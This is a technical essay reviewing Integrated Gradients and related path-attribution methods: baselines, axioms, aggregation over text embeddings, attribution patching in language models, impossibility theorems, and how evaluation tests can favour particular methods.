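In the ideal version of this method, every image moves in a straight line. Zhang and colleagues point out that the method is then IG with a different baseline for each input, so the rule meant to select a path selects a baseline instead. The learned paths are close to this ideal, only 2.3% longer than a straight line on the small photos of CIFAR-10 and 1.1% longer on the faces of CelebA-HQ.

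Most work on new paths doesn't compare them with a straight line between the same endpoints. Zhang and colleagues did this for some CIFAR-10 images, using the flow to find the baseline. The straight line did slightly better on deletion, and the flow's path did slightly better on insertion. If the flow's path was as straight in this test as in the main benchmark, the two paths barely differed in shape. Still, the result suggests that any advantage the flow has over IG with a fixed baseline comes mainly from the new baseline. In the main benchmark, the flow's deletion score on CIFAR-10 was 0.456, compared with 0.670 for IG (lower is better), but both had standard deviations of about 0.97.

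Generative paths also make the explanation depend on a second network. Zhang and colleagues trained the flow three times with different random seeds and explained the same classifier with each version. The rank correlation between the maps was 0.66. A second round of training, which made the paths straighter, raised it to 0.88. Both figures include changes in the baseline as well as the path, because each flow produces its own starting image. A user who sees two different maps could wrongly conclude that the classifier is unstable when only the flow has changed.

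### Why the axioms leave the path open

Zhang and colleagues prove that once the path is fixed, there is only one acceptable way to calculate the scores. Call

$$h_i(t) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}$$

the trace of feature $i$, the rate at which it changes the output along the path. They require the scores to satisfy completeness, a feature whose trace is always zero to score zero, and each feature's score to depend on the model only through that feature's own trace.

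The core of the proof is a comparison with a second model in which feature $i$ has the same trace and every other feature has a trace of zero. The other features then score zero, so by completeness feature $i$ must get the whole change in the output, which is $\int_0^1 h_i(t)\,dt$. Since feature $i$ has the same trace in the original model, its score there must also be this integral, which is the usual path integral. The argument requires such a second model, which may not exist if the path crosses itself.

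The uniqueness result depends heavily on the requirement about traces. This requirement rules out IDGI and ERIG, where a feature's share also depends on the gradients of other features. Someone who finds those methods reasonable will reject the requirement and therefore the result.

Someone who accepts every requirement still has to choose a path, because the integral satisfies them all on the straight line, a guided path and a spectral path but gives different scores on each. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that IG is the only single-path method that preserves symmetry, but Kapishnikov and colleagues reply that this proof concerns paths that have to work for every possible function. A path designed for one model needs only to treat that model's interchangeable features alike, and many paths do.

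The ambiguity is easiest to see on a closed path. In the running example, one such path goes from (0, 0) to (2, 0), then to (2, 1), and straight back to (0, 0). Its three legs give scores of (0, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −1), which add up to (−1, 1). This satisfies completeness, which requires only that the total be zero, but arguably both scores should be zero because the output ends where it began.

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested this using closed paths. They propose that a feature's true score is its average over all possible paths, which is zero for closed paths because every loop has a reverse that cancels it. They used 50 random loops for each of 200 ImageNet images, and on three networks the mean squared error of IG was 3.6 to 5.2 times that of Guided IG. However, as with max-sensitivity, a method can lower its error just by giving small scores, and Guided IG is designed to move pixels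 when their gradients are small.

The proposed true score also doesn't carry over well to ordinary explanations. A path from a baseline to a different input has no reverse with the same start and end, so nothing cancels, and the average depends on the weights someone chooses for the paths.

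## Do the findings hold for text and for a model's internal activations?

In an image, each feature is a single number, but a language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a long vector, called an embedding, for each one. In the standard version of BERT, a widely used text model, an embedding has 768 dimensions. IG treats every dimension as a feature, so it produces 768 scores per token. These scores mean nothing to a reader individually, so the program has to combine them into one score per token.

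### From a vector to a score

Colour images pose the same problem with three channels, but hundreds of dimensions leave much more room for scores to cancel. Suppose a model is linear and two tokens have two-dimensional embeddings:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Average gradient | (3, −6) | (1, 1) |
| Product, dimension by dimension | (6, −6) | (1, 1) |
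| Sum of the products | 0 | 2 |
| Euclidean norm of the products | 8.5 | 1.4 |
| Euclidean norm of the gradient | 6.7 | 1.4 |

The sum ranks B first, while both norms rank A first. Zero is the correct contribution for A because moving the whole token from its baseline to its actual embedding doesn't change the output. But the output is very sensitive to A's embedding in other directions, and a different word in that position could change the output a lot. As with colour channels, only the sum preserves completeness.

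Summing the gradient without the displacement is harder to defend. The sum measures how the output responds when every dimension rises by the same amount, and this direction has no particular meaning in an embedding. If you rotate the embedding space and adjust the next layer to compensate, the model computes the same outputs, but the gradient's sum changes. The gradient's Euclidean norm and its dot product with the displacement stay the same.

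The path is also stranger for text than for images, because the points on a straight line between two embeddings may not correspond to real words (Bau Lab's course notes, *Week 7*).

### BERT after randomisation

Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated their randomisation tests on a BERT model fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They summed the scores over the embedding dimensions and compared the maps by cosine similarity. After randomisation, the median similarity was close to zero with or without the displacement, whereas on images the displacement had kept the original picture visible.

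They say the difference arises because embeddings lack the strong visual structure of images and because positive and negative scores cancel when summed.

The earlier noise calculation for images supports only part of this. When two networks' gradients are unrelated, their signed scores have an average similarity of about zero for any displacement, with or without summing over dimensions. So a cosine similarity near zero can't show that the displacement matters less for text.

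Cancellation does affect the size of the scores. In the noise model, a token's summed score is the length of its displacement times a random number whose absolute value typically varies by about 76% around its mean. That much noise hides most differences in length between tokens. If the program took the norm of the 768 products instead, the random part would vary by only about 4%, assuming the displacements are roughly normally distributed, and the tokens with the longest displacements would score highest for both networks. By this calculation, the displacement could also be visible in text if the maps used norms, but Kokhlikyan and colleagues did not run this control.

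The version without the displacement may have a more basic problem. BERT applies layer normalisation to each embedding before doing anything else with it: it subtracts the embedding's mean over the dimensions and divides by the standard deviation. Adding the same constant to all 768 numbers therefore has no effect on the output, and the gradient with respect to the embedding $e$ must satisfy

$$\sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_k} = 0$$

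for trained and random weights alike. If a program takes the gradient before this step and sums it over the dimensions, the result is rounding error.

For the sentence "it is such a fantastic movie", the number published beside the token scores, apparently their total, is 4.3 for the trained network with the displacement. Without the displacement, it is at most $6 \times 10^{-7}$ in magnitude, both for the trained network and at all 14 stages of randomisation. If the scores without the displacement are only rounding errors, the similarity between those maps is weak evidence about the average gradient.

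### Planted shortcuts

A better test is to plant a feature that the model is known to use. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted new tokens into sentences from three datasets so that these tokens alone determined the label. In the simplest case, one token meant label 0 and another meant label 1. In the harder cases, the label depended on a combination of two tokens or on the order of two tokens.

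They added these sentences to the original training data, making it 20% larger. Models trained on the expanded data correctly classified at least 99.7% of new sentences with shortcuts, while models trained only on the original data got 50%, which is chance. The planted tokens are therefore the right answer for an attribution method to find. Precision is the share of planted tokens that the method ranks in its top k, where k is the number of planted tokens.

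The table shows precision averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads text in sequence. All IG rows use logits.

| Token score | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Euclidean norm | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient, mean over dimensions | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gradient × input, summed | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| IG from an all-zero baseline, summed | 0.44 | 0.88 |
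| IG from a mask or unknown-word token, summed | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| IG from a padding token, summed | 0.36 | 0.82 |

For BERT, replacing the mean of the gradient with its norm more than doubles the precision. The gradients are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the final processing. It makes no difference whether the norm is the Euclidean norm or the sum of absolute values.

Layer normalisation may explain why the summed products do so badly on BERT. Doubling an embedding doubles its standard deviation too, so the normalised embedding stays the same, and for gradients taken just before this step,

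$$\sum_k e_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_k} \approx 0.$$

With an all-zero baseline, the displacement is the embedding itself, so it points in a direction that doesn't affect the model's output. The score is then just numerical error, which tends to be larger for tokens with larger gradients but has an arbitrary sign. Such a score would rank a single planted token first somewhat less than half the time. Gradient × input did so in 29%, 59% and 41% of cases on the three datasets.

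It would also explain why IG from the all-zero baseline had the same precision on BERT as gradient × input, to two decimals, in all nine settings. If rescaling an embedding changes nothing, the output is flat along almost the whole path from zero and the gradient keeps its direction, so averaging over the path adds no information. With a mask-token baseline, the displacement has a different direction, and precision rises to 0.65. The explanation doesn't cover why the padding token did even worse than zero.

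The LSTM results were the opposite. Its gradient norm was good at finding single planted tokens on two of the three datasets but usually found only one of two planted tokens, while the summed products did much better. The best way to combine the dimensions for one architecture can therefore be close to the worst for another. Bastings and colleagues suspect that the models differ because BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy.

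Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference on either model, except in a few cases on BERT where IG was applied to probabilities. The choice of output mattered more. With the mask token as the baseline, IG averages 0.65 on logits but only 0.46 on probabilities, even with 1,000 steps. Each result comes from a single training run, and a new token that determines the label is easier to detect than most real shortcuts.

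### Tokens in a larger model

The path made a large difference in a more recent comparison on the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) ranked the input tokens by several methods and ran two tests on each ranking. In the first, they replaced the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens with zeros, which should lower the probability of the right answer. In the second, they replaced the embeddings of all the other tokens, which should preserve it. The table shows the area under the second test's curve minus the area under the first's, so higher is better.

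| Ranking | Known 1000 (facts) | SQuAD v2.0 (questions about a passage) | IMDb (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| IG | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |

Multiplying by the input clearly helps on one dataset, and averaging the gradient over the path helps on all three. Llama normalises only a copy of each embedding and adds the result of its computation on that copy to the original. The size of the embedding therefore still matters, and BERT's problem with rescaled embeddings doesn't arise in the same form.

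The gradient alone does no better than a random ranking on two of the datasets, but it scores 0.98 on BERT. Aggregation could explain much of this difference, as it does for the two gradient rows in the shortcut experiment. The tests also differ, because setting an embedding to zero measures its contribution relative to zero, which favours methods that include the displacement, while a shortcut test checks only whether the model uses the token.

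Even IG's good results here are not exceptional. Ranking tokens by their attention weights in the model's last layer, which requires no gradients, scored 19.57, 60.08 and 11.89, slightly better than IG on two datasets.

### The same product inside a network

Researchers also use the product of displacement and gradient to find which internal parts of a language model produce a given behaviour. They can check these scores directly by replacing an internal activation and rerunning the rest of the model.

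This direct check is called activation patching. It needs two similar inputs, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", which should be followed by "are" and "is". The experimenter runs the model on one sentence (the clean input), replaces one activation with its value from the other (the corrupted input), and measures how the output changes. Doing this for every connection between components is slow, because even GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, has 32,491 of them.

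Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a single gradient. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\nabla_v L,$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted sentences, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean sentence. This is a displacement times a gradient at one point, so saturation can mislead it just as it misleads gradient × input.

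Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replaced the single gradient with an average over five points. They move the embeddings of the whole input from the corrupted sentence to the clean one in equal steps and compute the gradient for $v$ at each. The displacement stays the same, so comparing the two versions isolates the effect of where the gradient is computed. However, the activation $z_u$ doesn't generally move in a straight line when the embeddings do, so multiplying its total displacement by the average gradient doesn't guarantee completeness, as with the curved paths discussed earlier.

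The averaging is essential when the loss is the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the normal ones. On the clean sentence the divergence is at its minimum of zero. Its gradient there is also zero, so attribution patching gives every connection a score of zero. Near the minimum the divergence grows roughly like $a^2/2$, where $a$ is the size of the change. If patching moves $a$ from 0 to 1, the true effect is 0.5. The integrated form averages the five gradients, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and gives 0.4.

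### Does averaging the gradient improve the estimates?

Hanna and colleagues compared both versions with real activation patching on six tasks for GPT-2 small. The answer depends on the measure:

- The Pearson correlation with the patching effects was above 0.8 on every task for the integrated form, and always lower for the single gradient.
- The total estimation error was not consistently lower.
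- Over the ranking of all connections, the single gradient agreed better with patching.
- Among roughly the top 50 connections, the integrated form agreed better.

The last two results are compatible because most connections have almost no effect and their order matters little, whereas a Pearson correlation depends heavily on the few large effects. The top of the ranking matters most here because the goal is to find a circuit, a small set of connections that reproduces the model's behaviour when the experimenter corrupts all the others.

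Hanna and colleagues score a circuit's faithfulness as $(m - b')/(b - b')$, where $m$ is the circuit's performance and $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's performance on clean and corrupted inputs. A circuit that does as well as the full model scores 1. The integrated form matched or beat the single gradient on all six tasks. For naming a capital's country, the gain was at least 0.2 at every circuit size. For choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, the single gradient's circuits didn't work at all below 1,000 connections, because it didn't give a high score to one essential connection. That connection runs from the input embeddings to the first MLP, a block that processes each token separately.

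But on a task where the model must work out which of two people receives an object, both versions levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits chosen by real patching quickly passed 0.8. Real patching doesn't always find the best circuit, though. For naming the category a word belongs to, the integrated form with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 connections, and neither patching-based circuit did as well. Patching measures each connection while all the others are intact, which can miss effects that depend on several connections together, so even a score that correctly predicts the effect of every single replacement can lead to a poor circuit.

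The variant that moves the outputs of internal components instead of the input embeddings performed about as well but took longer, because the computation it needs grows with the number of layers.

### Removing one factor at a time inside Llama

Jantsch and colleagues also ran something close to a factor ablation. They ranked the attention heads (units that move information between tokens) and MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by different quantities. They then removed or restored the top-ranked components and scored the results as they did for tokens. In the IOI task, the model has to identify who receives an object.

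| Ranking | Known 1000 | IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.78 | 5.69 |
| Gradient alone | 27.34 | 30.95 |
| Size of the component's contribution alone | 67.19 | 65.01 |
| Attribution patching | 81.39 | 84.39 |
| Attention heads only, by size of activation | 92.77 | 92.92 |

Leaving out the gradient lowers the score by 14 to 19 points, and leaving out the activation lowers it by more than 50. This is the reverse of the shortcut experiment on BERT, where the gradient's norm alone did best. The difference may be partly because this test sets components to zero. If a component is already close to zero, this changes the result little, even when the model is very sensitive to that component. In the same way, a deletion test that turns pixels black has no effect on pixels that are already black.

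The method in the last row needs no gradient and still has the best score of the five. But it ranks only attention heads, which gives it an advantage unrelated to activation size. Ranking only neurons by activation gives a score of about 27 on both tasks, so restoring the heads seems to matter more than the order within either group. Nearly all the non-random rankings did about equally well when components were removed, and the differences come from restoring them.

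### Edits to the activations of reasoning models

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, tested IG on two newer models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They asked the models to judge people's accounts of ethical conflicts, with or without a sentence suggesting that the writer was in the wrong. They then trained a small network to edit each token's activations in the middle of the model, to make the model's output without the suggestion resemble its output with the suggestion, or the reverse.

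Here, IG scores the edit at each token. The baseline is no edits, the displacement is the edit, and the path scales all the edits up together in 16 steps. The scores divide up how much closer the edits bring the output probabilities to their target. To check a score, Im and colleagues removed the edit at that token, kept the rest and measured the change.

In each response they checked ten edits, the five with the largest IG scores and five at random. The median rank correlations with the measured effects were:

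| | Gemma | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit alone | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RelP | 0.18 | 0.16 |

RelP replaces some of the network's derivatives with simpler rules and uses a single backward pass. The second row is another factor ablation because it uses only the size of the edit, which is the displacement without the gradient. On DeepSeek, edit size alone achieves more than three-quarters of IG's correlation. It doesn't indicate whether an edit is helpful or harmful, which may explain part of the gap.

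The choice of edits probably raises IG's correlations. If five edits have large positive scores and five have small ones, a method that separates the two groups but orders the edits at random within each group gets an average correlation of 0.76. Correlations of 0.58 and 0.68 are therefore weak evidence that IG can rank the important edits against each other. When Im and colleagues included every token in ten responses per model, the correlation was lower. They suspect that the order of the many tokens with small scores is mostly noise.

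Jantsch and colleagues saw the same pattern with their own method, which isn't path-based. On Llama, its rank correlation with activation patching was 0.905 among the attention heads that had an effect, but 0.39 over all 1,024 heads, about 900 of which had almost no effect. A method can therefore rank the top components well despite a low overall correlation, but only measurements on those components can establish that it does.

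The largest scores often fell on the question at the end of the prompt and on filler such as line breaks and indentation. Im and colleagues also replaced the original model's activations at those tokens with the ones from the other prompt, without using the trained edits. This moved the outputs 16.2% of the way to the target for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, several times as far as replacing the same number of random tokens. The activations at those tokens therefore matter in the original model, although most of the suggestion's influence must pass through other activations.

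### An argument for the straight path

One argument for IG's straight path applies to activations but not to pixels. A pixel is a natural unit, but the axes of an activation space are often arbitrary, because rotating the space and compensating in the next layer leaves the model's outputs the same. One can therefore choose axes so that the first lies along the displacement from the baseline to the input. All the other coordinates then have the same value at the input as at the baseline, so according to this argument they should get no credit.

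On the straight path they never move, so they always score zero. On other paths they can get credit. Take the running example again, $f = x_1x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1), and use the coordinates

$$u = \frac{2x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{5}}, \qquad v = \frac{2x_2 - x_1}{\sqrt{5}}.$$

The coordinate $v$ is 0 at both endpoints. The straight path attributes the full 2 to $u$, while the path that moves $x_1$ first attributes 1.4 to $u$ and 0.6 to $v$.

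The general proof uses a function such as $u\,e^{-cv^2}$ with a large $c$, which equals $u$ on the straight line and falls almost to zero beside it. A path that leaves the line at $u_1$ and returns at $u_2$ attributes to $v$ a loss of about $u_1$ and then a gain of about $u_2$. If $u$ increases along the path, the net attribution to $v$, about $u_2 - u_1$, is positive. Averaging over several such paths can't remove it, because none of them gives $v$ a negative attribution. Among the path methods and their averages, only the straight line satisfies the requirement for every function.

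The requirement is the same rule that gives black pixels a score of zero with a black baseline, and the stroke and the gap showed how misleading that can be. It is also stronger than requiring that the scores not depend on the choice of axes. The sum of the scores over all the dimensions of an activation is the same in any rotated coordinates, even on curved paths, so the argument matters mainly for people who want scores for individual directions.

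Some interpretability researchers reject IG for activations more generally. They see no reason to care about the gradient near the baseline, where the model never operates, and doubt that completeness is worth having. Defenders reply that without some constraint on the total, it is unclear what the scores are shares of. Another objection is that replacing an activation with its baseline value takes one run of the model, while IG takes many. This is true for a single connection, but IG can take less compute when scoring all the connections between two layers, because one backward pass covers many of them.

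The argument doesn't determine which baseline to use. Two obvious choices for activations are zero and the average over a dataset, but both can produce scores that don't add up from layer to layer. Feeding a layer the previous layer's average activation generally doesn't produce that layer's own average, and a layer with a sigmoid function outputs 0.5 when its input is 0.

If the direction of the displacement always gets all the credit, then every input has its own "important direction", and the scores for a single input can't be used to identify the directions that the network reuses across inputs. Finding those requires combining scores from many inputs. Adding the scores lets positive and negative values cancel, as they do when added across the dimensions of an embedding. Taking the root mean square avoids this, but the combined scores no longer satisfy completeness.

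## When do these results justify trusting an explanation?

A user may draw any of three conclusions from an attribution map, each of which needs different evidence: that the map reflects the particular model being explained, that it ranks the features by their effect on the output, or that it shows what would happen if a feature changed.

The gradient is the only part of the IG formula that depends on the network, so a map can reflect a particular model only through the gradient. Randomisation tests check whether the map changes when the experimenter randomises the model's weights, although IG's result depends on whether the experimenter keeps the signs of the attributions. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights, and a noisy map passes easily.

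A ranking by effect depends on every factor, because the displacement and the baseline determine what counts as an effect. In the investment example, ranking the two investments by gradient gives the opposite order from ranking them by contribution, and both orders are correct. Deletion tests, insertion tests and planted shortcuts all provide evidence about rankings.

Rankings can also be unstable when features move together in the data. Suppose $x_1 = x_2$ in every training example. Models that compute $x_1$, $x_2$ or their average then make identical predictions on such data, but for the input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), IG gives (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), respectively. Each attribution is correct for its own model, but retraining could reverse the ranking. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, compare ranking such a pair to flipping a coin. They propose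 averaging attributions from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, over an ensemble of models. This average describes the ensemble, but a user may need an explanation of the one model that made the decision.

The effect of changing a feature depends on the gradient near the input, but IG combines that gradient with those from the rest of the path. In the two-region function that Yang and colleagues used to argue for local baselines, IG from (0, 0) ranks $x_2$ higher at (1.5, 1.5) but $x_1$ higher at (4, 4), where the scores are (10, 6). Yet raising $x_1$ by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the output at both points. Changing the feature and running the model again tests its effect directly.

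Sarpong and Commey found applied papers claiming that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's score. This is wrong even for a linear model, where the change is $w_i$ and the IG score is $w_i$ times the displacement. They also warn against treating scores as facts about the world. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise and a second sensor records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so IG correctly gives the second sensor a nonzero score, even though its reading alone contains no information about the signal.

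### Why completeness is weak evidence

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores and leaves their division open. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it is one equation with 150,528 unknowns. Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Local Completeness*, point out that anyone can impose it afterwards by multiplying every score by

$$\frac{f(x) - f(x')}{\sum_i A_i},$$

provided the scores don't sum to zero. Even a flat map, with the same score everywhere, then satisfies completeness. They add that several well-regarded methods lack the property and still do well in tests, so it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation.

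One proposal is to require the scores to sum to the change in the classifier's output for parts of an image as well as for the whole. In its example, a classifier's probability for "great grey owl" is 0.8 higher for a photo than for a black image, and also 0.8 higher for each of three copies of the photo with different areas blacked out. If the scores of the visible pixels have to sum to 0.8 in all four cases, and no score is negative, only the central strip that is visible in all of them, which contains the owl, can have nonzero scores.

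Their method adjusts a map to reduce the gaps over many random masks. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{2|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\frac{1}{|m|}\Big(r(x^m) - \sum_{i \in m} A_i\Big)^2,$$

where $M$ is the set of masks, $|m|$ is the number of pixels that mask $m$ leaves visible, and $r(x^m)$ is the output on the masked image minus the output on the baseline.

The gaps usually can't all be zero. In the running example, $f = x_1x_2$ with input (2, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the output is 0 when only one feature is visible and 2 when both are. For every gap to be zero, both scores would have to be 0 and also add up to 2. Minimising the formula over these three masks gives (0.5, 0.5), which leaves a gap for every mask. Sensitivity-n tests much the same agreement, and IG did poorly on that test even though its scores satisfy completeness for the whole image.

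Completeness can force a misleading answer. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, give the example $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). IG scores both features zero, yet setting either one to 0 would raise the output from 0 to 1. They explain the zeros as cancellation along the straight path and suggest averaging over other paths. But the gradient is zero everywhere on this path, so nothing cancels. Averaging doesn't necessarily help either. Moving $x_1$ first gives the scores (1, −1), moving $x_2$ first gives (−1, 1), and their average is (0, 0). Since the output is the same at both endpoints, any method that satisfies completeness and symmetry must score both features zero.

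### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that complete and linear methods, including IG and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet.

Three models of a single feature show why. Take 0 as the baseline and 2 as the input:

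| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $x/2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B: $x$ up to 1.5, then $3 - x$ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| C: $x$ up to 1, then constant | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The feature scores 1 in all three. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that completeness and sensitivity(b) allow only this score, even if the input has other features that the model ignores. With linearity, the scores are also uniquely determined for sums of such models.

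Suppose someone uses the score to decide whether raising $x$ slightly would raise the output. Any rule based on the score must treat A and B alike. If it answers "yes" with probability $p$, it is right about A with probability $p$ and about B with probability $1 - p$, so its average accuracy across the two is no better than a coin flip's. The model class must be rich because knowing that the model was linear would rule out B and C. The example also needs some distance between the baseline and the region of interest, so that the models can differ in that region and compensate elsewhere.

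Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to recourse, where a rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change, and to the search for spurious features. The theorem still allows several approaches. Attribution works for linear models, and the plain gradient can predict the effect of tiny changes, as the last column of the table shows. One can also skip attribution and query the model repeatedly. For example, evaluating it at 2 and 2.1 distinguishes A, B and C. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends defining the task concretely first, since repeated queries can then outperform more complex methods.

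The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish that IG is misleading on a typical trained network. In the LSTM, for example, IG found 88% of the planted shortcut tokens. Sarpong and Commey present the theorem as proof that no method can have every property on a short list of desirable ones, and that methods will therefore inevitably disagree. This claim is looser than the one about inference from complete and linear scores.

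One response is to give up the two axioms. *Prospector Heads* (2024) introduces a method for finding important tokens whose scores don't have to sum to the prediction, and cites the theorem as a main motivation. This avoids the theorem's assumptions but doesn't by itself guarantee that the scores can be trusted, because random scores don't have to sum to the prediction either.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also consider the axioms too restrictive. They show that for a smooth model, any complete and linear method that satisfies sensitivity(b) gives

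$$A(x, f) = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + A(x, R),$$

where $x_0$ is any chosen point and $R$ is what remains of $f$ after a linear approximation there. They conclude that all these methods resemble gradient × input and may share its faults, such as behaving like an edge detector. But their bound on the last term grows with the model's curvature and the number of features, so it is weak for a deep image classifier. Even for $x_1x_2$ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), taking $x_0$ at the input gives a first term of (1, 1). IG gives (0.5, 0.5), so the remainder is as large as the scores.

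The plain gradient has its own impossibility result. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider all the functions a model could be, given its prediction at one input, and discard those that would have produced a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if this lowers the set's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well its functions can fit random labels. If the model could be any differentiable function, the gradient is not informative, because a function can have that gradient at the input and still bend sharply right next to it.

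The gradient becomes informative if the model is known to have low gradients and low curvature, or if the explanation holds over a whole region around the input. A limit on curvature also determines how small a "tiny" change must be. If the slope for a feature changes by at most $L$ per unit, the gradient predicts the effect of a change $\delta$ to within $L\delta^2/2$. With a slope of 0.5, $L = 2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the output rises by between 0.04 and 0.06. Günther and colleagues doubt that current local explanations would be appropriate without such information under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which concerns the right to an explanation.

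### How a test can reward the wrong factor

A deletion test that replaces removed pixels with IG's baseline can't detect when IG wrongly assigns a pixel zero, which gives IG an advantage over other methods. If the baseline and the replacement are both black, the plain gradient may rank black pixels highly, and removing them doesn't change the image. A map of the displacement alone (input minus baseline) would have the same advantage as IG.

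Cai and colleagues defend replacing inputs with their baseline values because IG's scores measure contributions relative to the baseline, so a different replacement would test something else. This is a good argument for checking IG's contributions, but a weaker one for comparing IG with the gradient, which has no baseline.

Networks never see images with missing pixels in training, so Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019. It removes the top-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset and trains a new network on the result. If accuracy falls a lot, the ranking is supposed to have found the important pixels. When Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels this way, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients (IG) all did worse than a random ranking.

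They trace much of this to the signs of the scores. Removing the highest-scoring pixels first leaves those with large negative scores, which often lie on the object and help the new network recognise it. A pixel can get a negative score for a class probability even when it raises that class's logit, because it may raise other logits more.

Their alternative keeps the top-ranked pixels and retrains only the network's final classification layer, which can be about 100 times as fast as full retraining. They compare the resulting accuracy with the accuracy after removing the pixels with the largest absolute scores. The table shows the area between the two accuracy curves on ImageNet, where higher is better and a random ranking would get about zero.

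| | ResNet-50 | SwinT (image transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient × input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| IG | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| IG with smoothing | 30.07 | 30.05 |

On ResNet-50, multiplying the gradient by the input gives 10.2 points of IG's 18.7-point lead over the gradient. The comparison doesn't include the displacement alone, so it can't show how much of this gain comes from the choice of replacement. The same question applies to MNIST, where IG scored 72.5 and the gradient 26.0. If the baseline was black, nearly 80% of the pixels had zero displacement, and keeping the bright pixels would have been a good strategy for any network.

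IG was barely better than random on SwinT. Cai and colleagues suspect that the path has a long saturated stretch, which would explain why IG and gradient × input did about equally well. Smoothing helped both the gradient and IG considerably, so noise was probably a cause too.

The ranking of methods can reverse when the replacement differs from the baseline. Yang and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a mean value, while IG used a black baseline. On 50,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-34, IG's deletion score (lower is better) was 0.425, worse than both the random ranking's 0.356 and the plain gradient's 0.175. On insertion (higher is better), IG scored 0.489, the gradient 0.487 and the random ranking 0.355. IG used only 20 steps, and the test differed from Cai and colleagues' test in other ways, so the replacement may not explain the whole reversal.

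A map can score well on stability measures while ignoring the gradient. With a fixed baseline, a map of the displacement alone changes exactly as much as the input does, so its max-sensitivity is the size of the perturbation for every network. Dividing the output equally among the pixels, as ERIG does at high temperatures, also looks stable. A faithful map sometimes has to change abruptly. For example, small changes affect $\max(x_1, x_2)$ only through $x_1$ at (1, 0.99) and only through $x_2$ at (0.99, 1).

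Instability is still a practical problem if someone can exploit it. Sarpong and Commey describe attacks that alter an image almost imperceptibly and leave the prediction nearly the same, but substantially change the gradient map. In a ReLU network, the output is made of linear pieces, so the gradient can jump where two pieces meet even though the output doesn't.

A map can get a perfect localisation score without using the classifier at all. For example, a separate program that outlines birds would score perfectly even if the classifier recognised the birds by the branches they sit on. Similarly, with a black baseline and a bright bird against dark foliage, the displacement is larger on the bird, so it weights the map towards the bird regardless of which pixels the classifier relies on.

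Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject tests based on removing features as crude and would instead judge an explanation by the error between the attribution result and its target. If this means comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output, it is the same as testing completeness, and a flat map rescaled to match that change would have no error.

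### The case for using path methods anyway

The axioms rule out some bad methods, but they can't show that a particular attribution map is correct. Sensitivity(b) excludes giving every feature an equal share, since that credits features the model ignores. Implementation invariance excludes guided backpropagation, whose altered gradients depend on how the network is implemented. Someone choosing a method without a ground truth has reason to avoid these errors.

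IG also takes much less computation than testing every pixel separately. With 200 steps, it scores every pixel of an image using 200 gradient computations. Blacking out the pixels of a 224 by 224 image one at a time takes 50,176 runs and still misses effects that depend on several pixels together. IG can therefore help narrow the search to a few regions worth testing directly. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues traced the identical atom scores in the molecule network to a flaw that they could confirm in the architecture.

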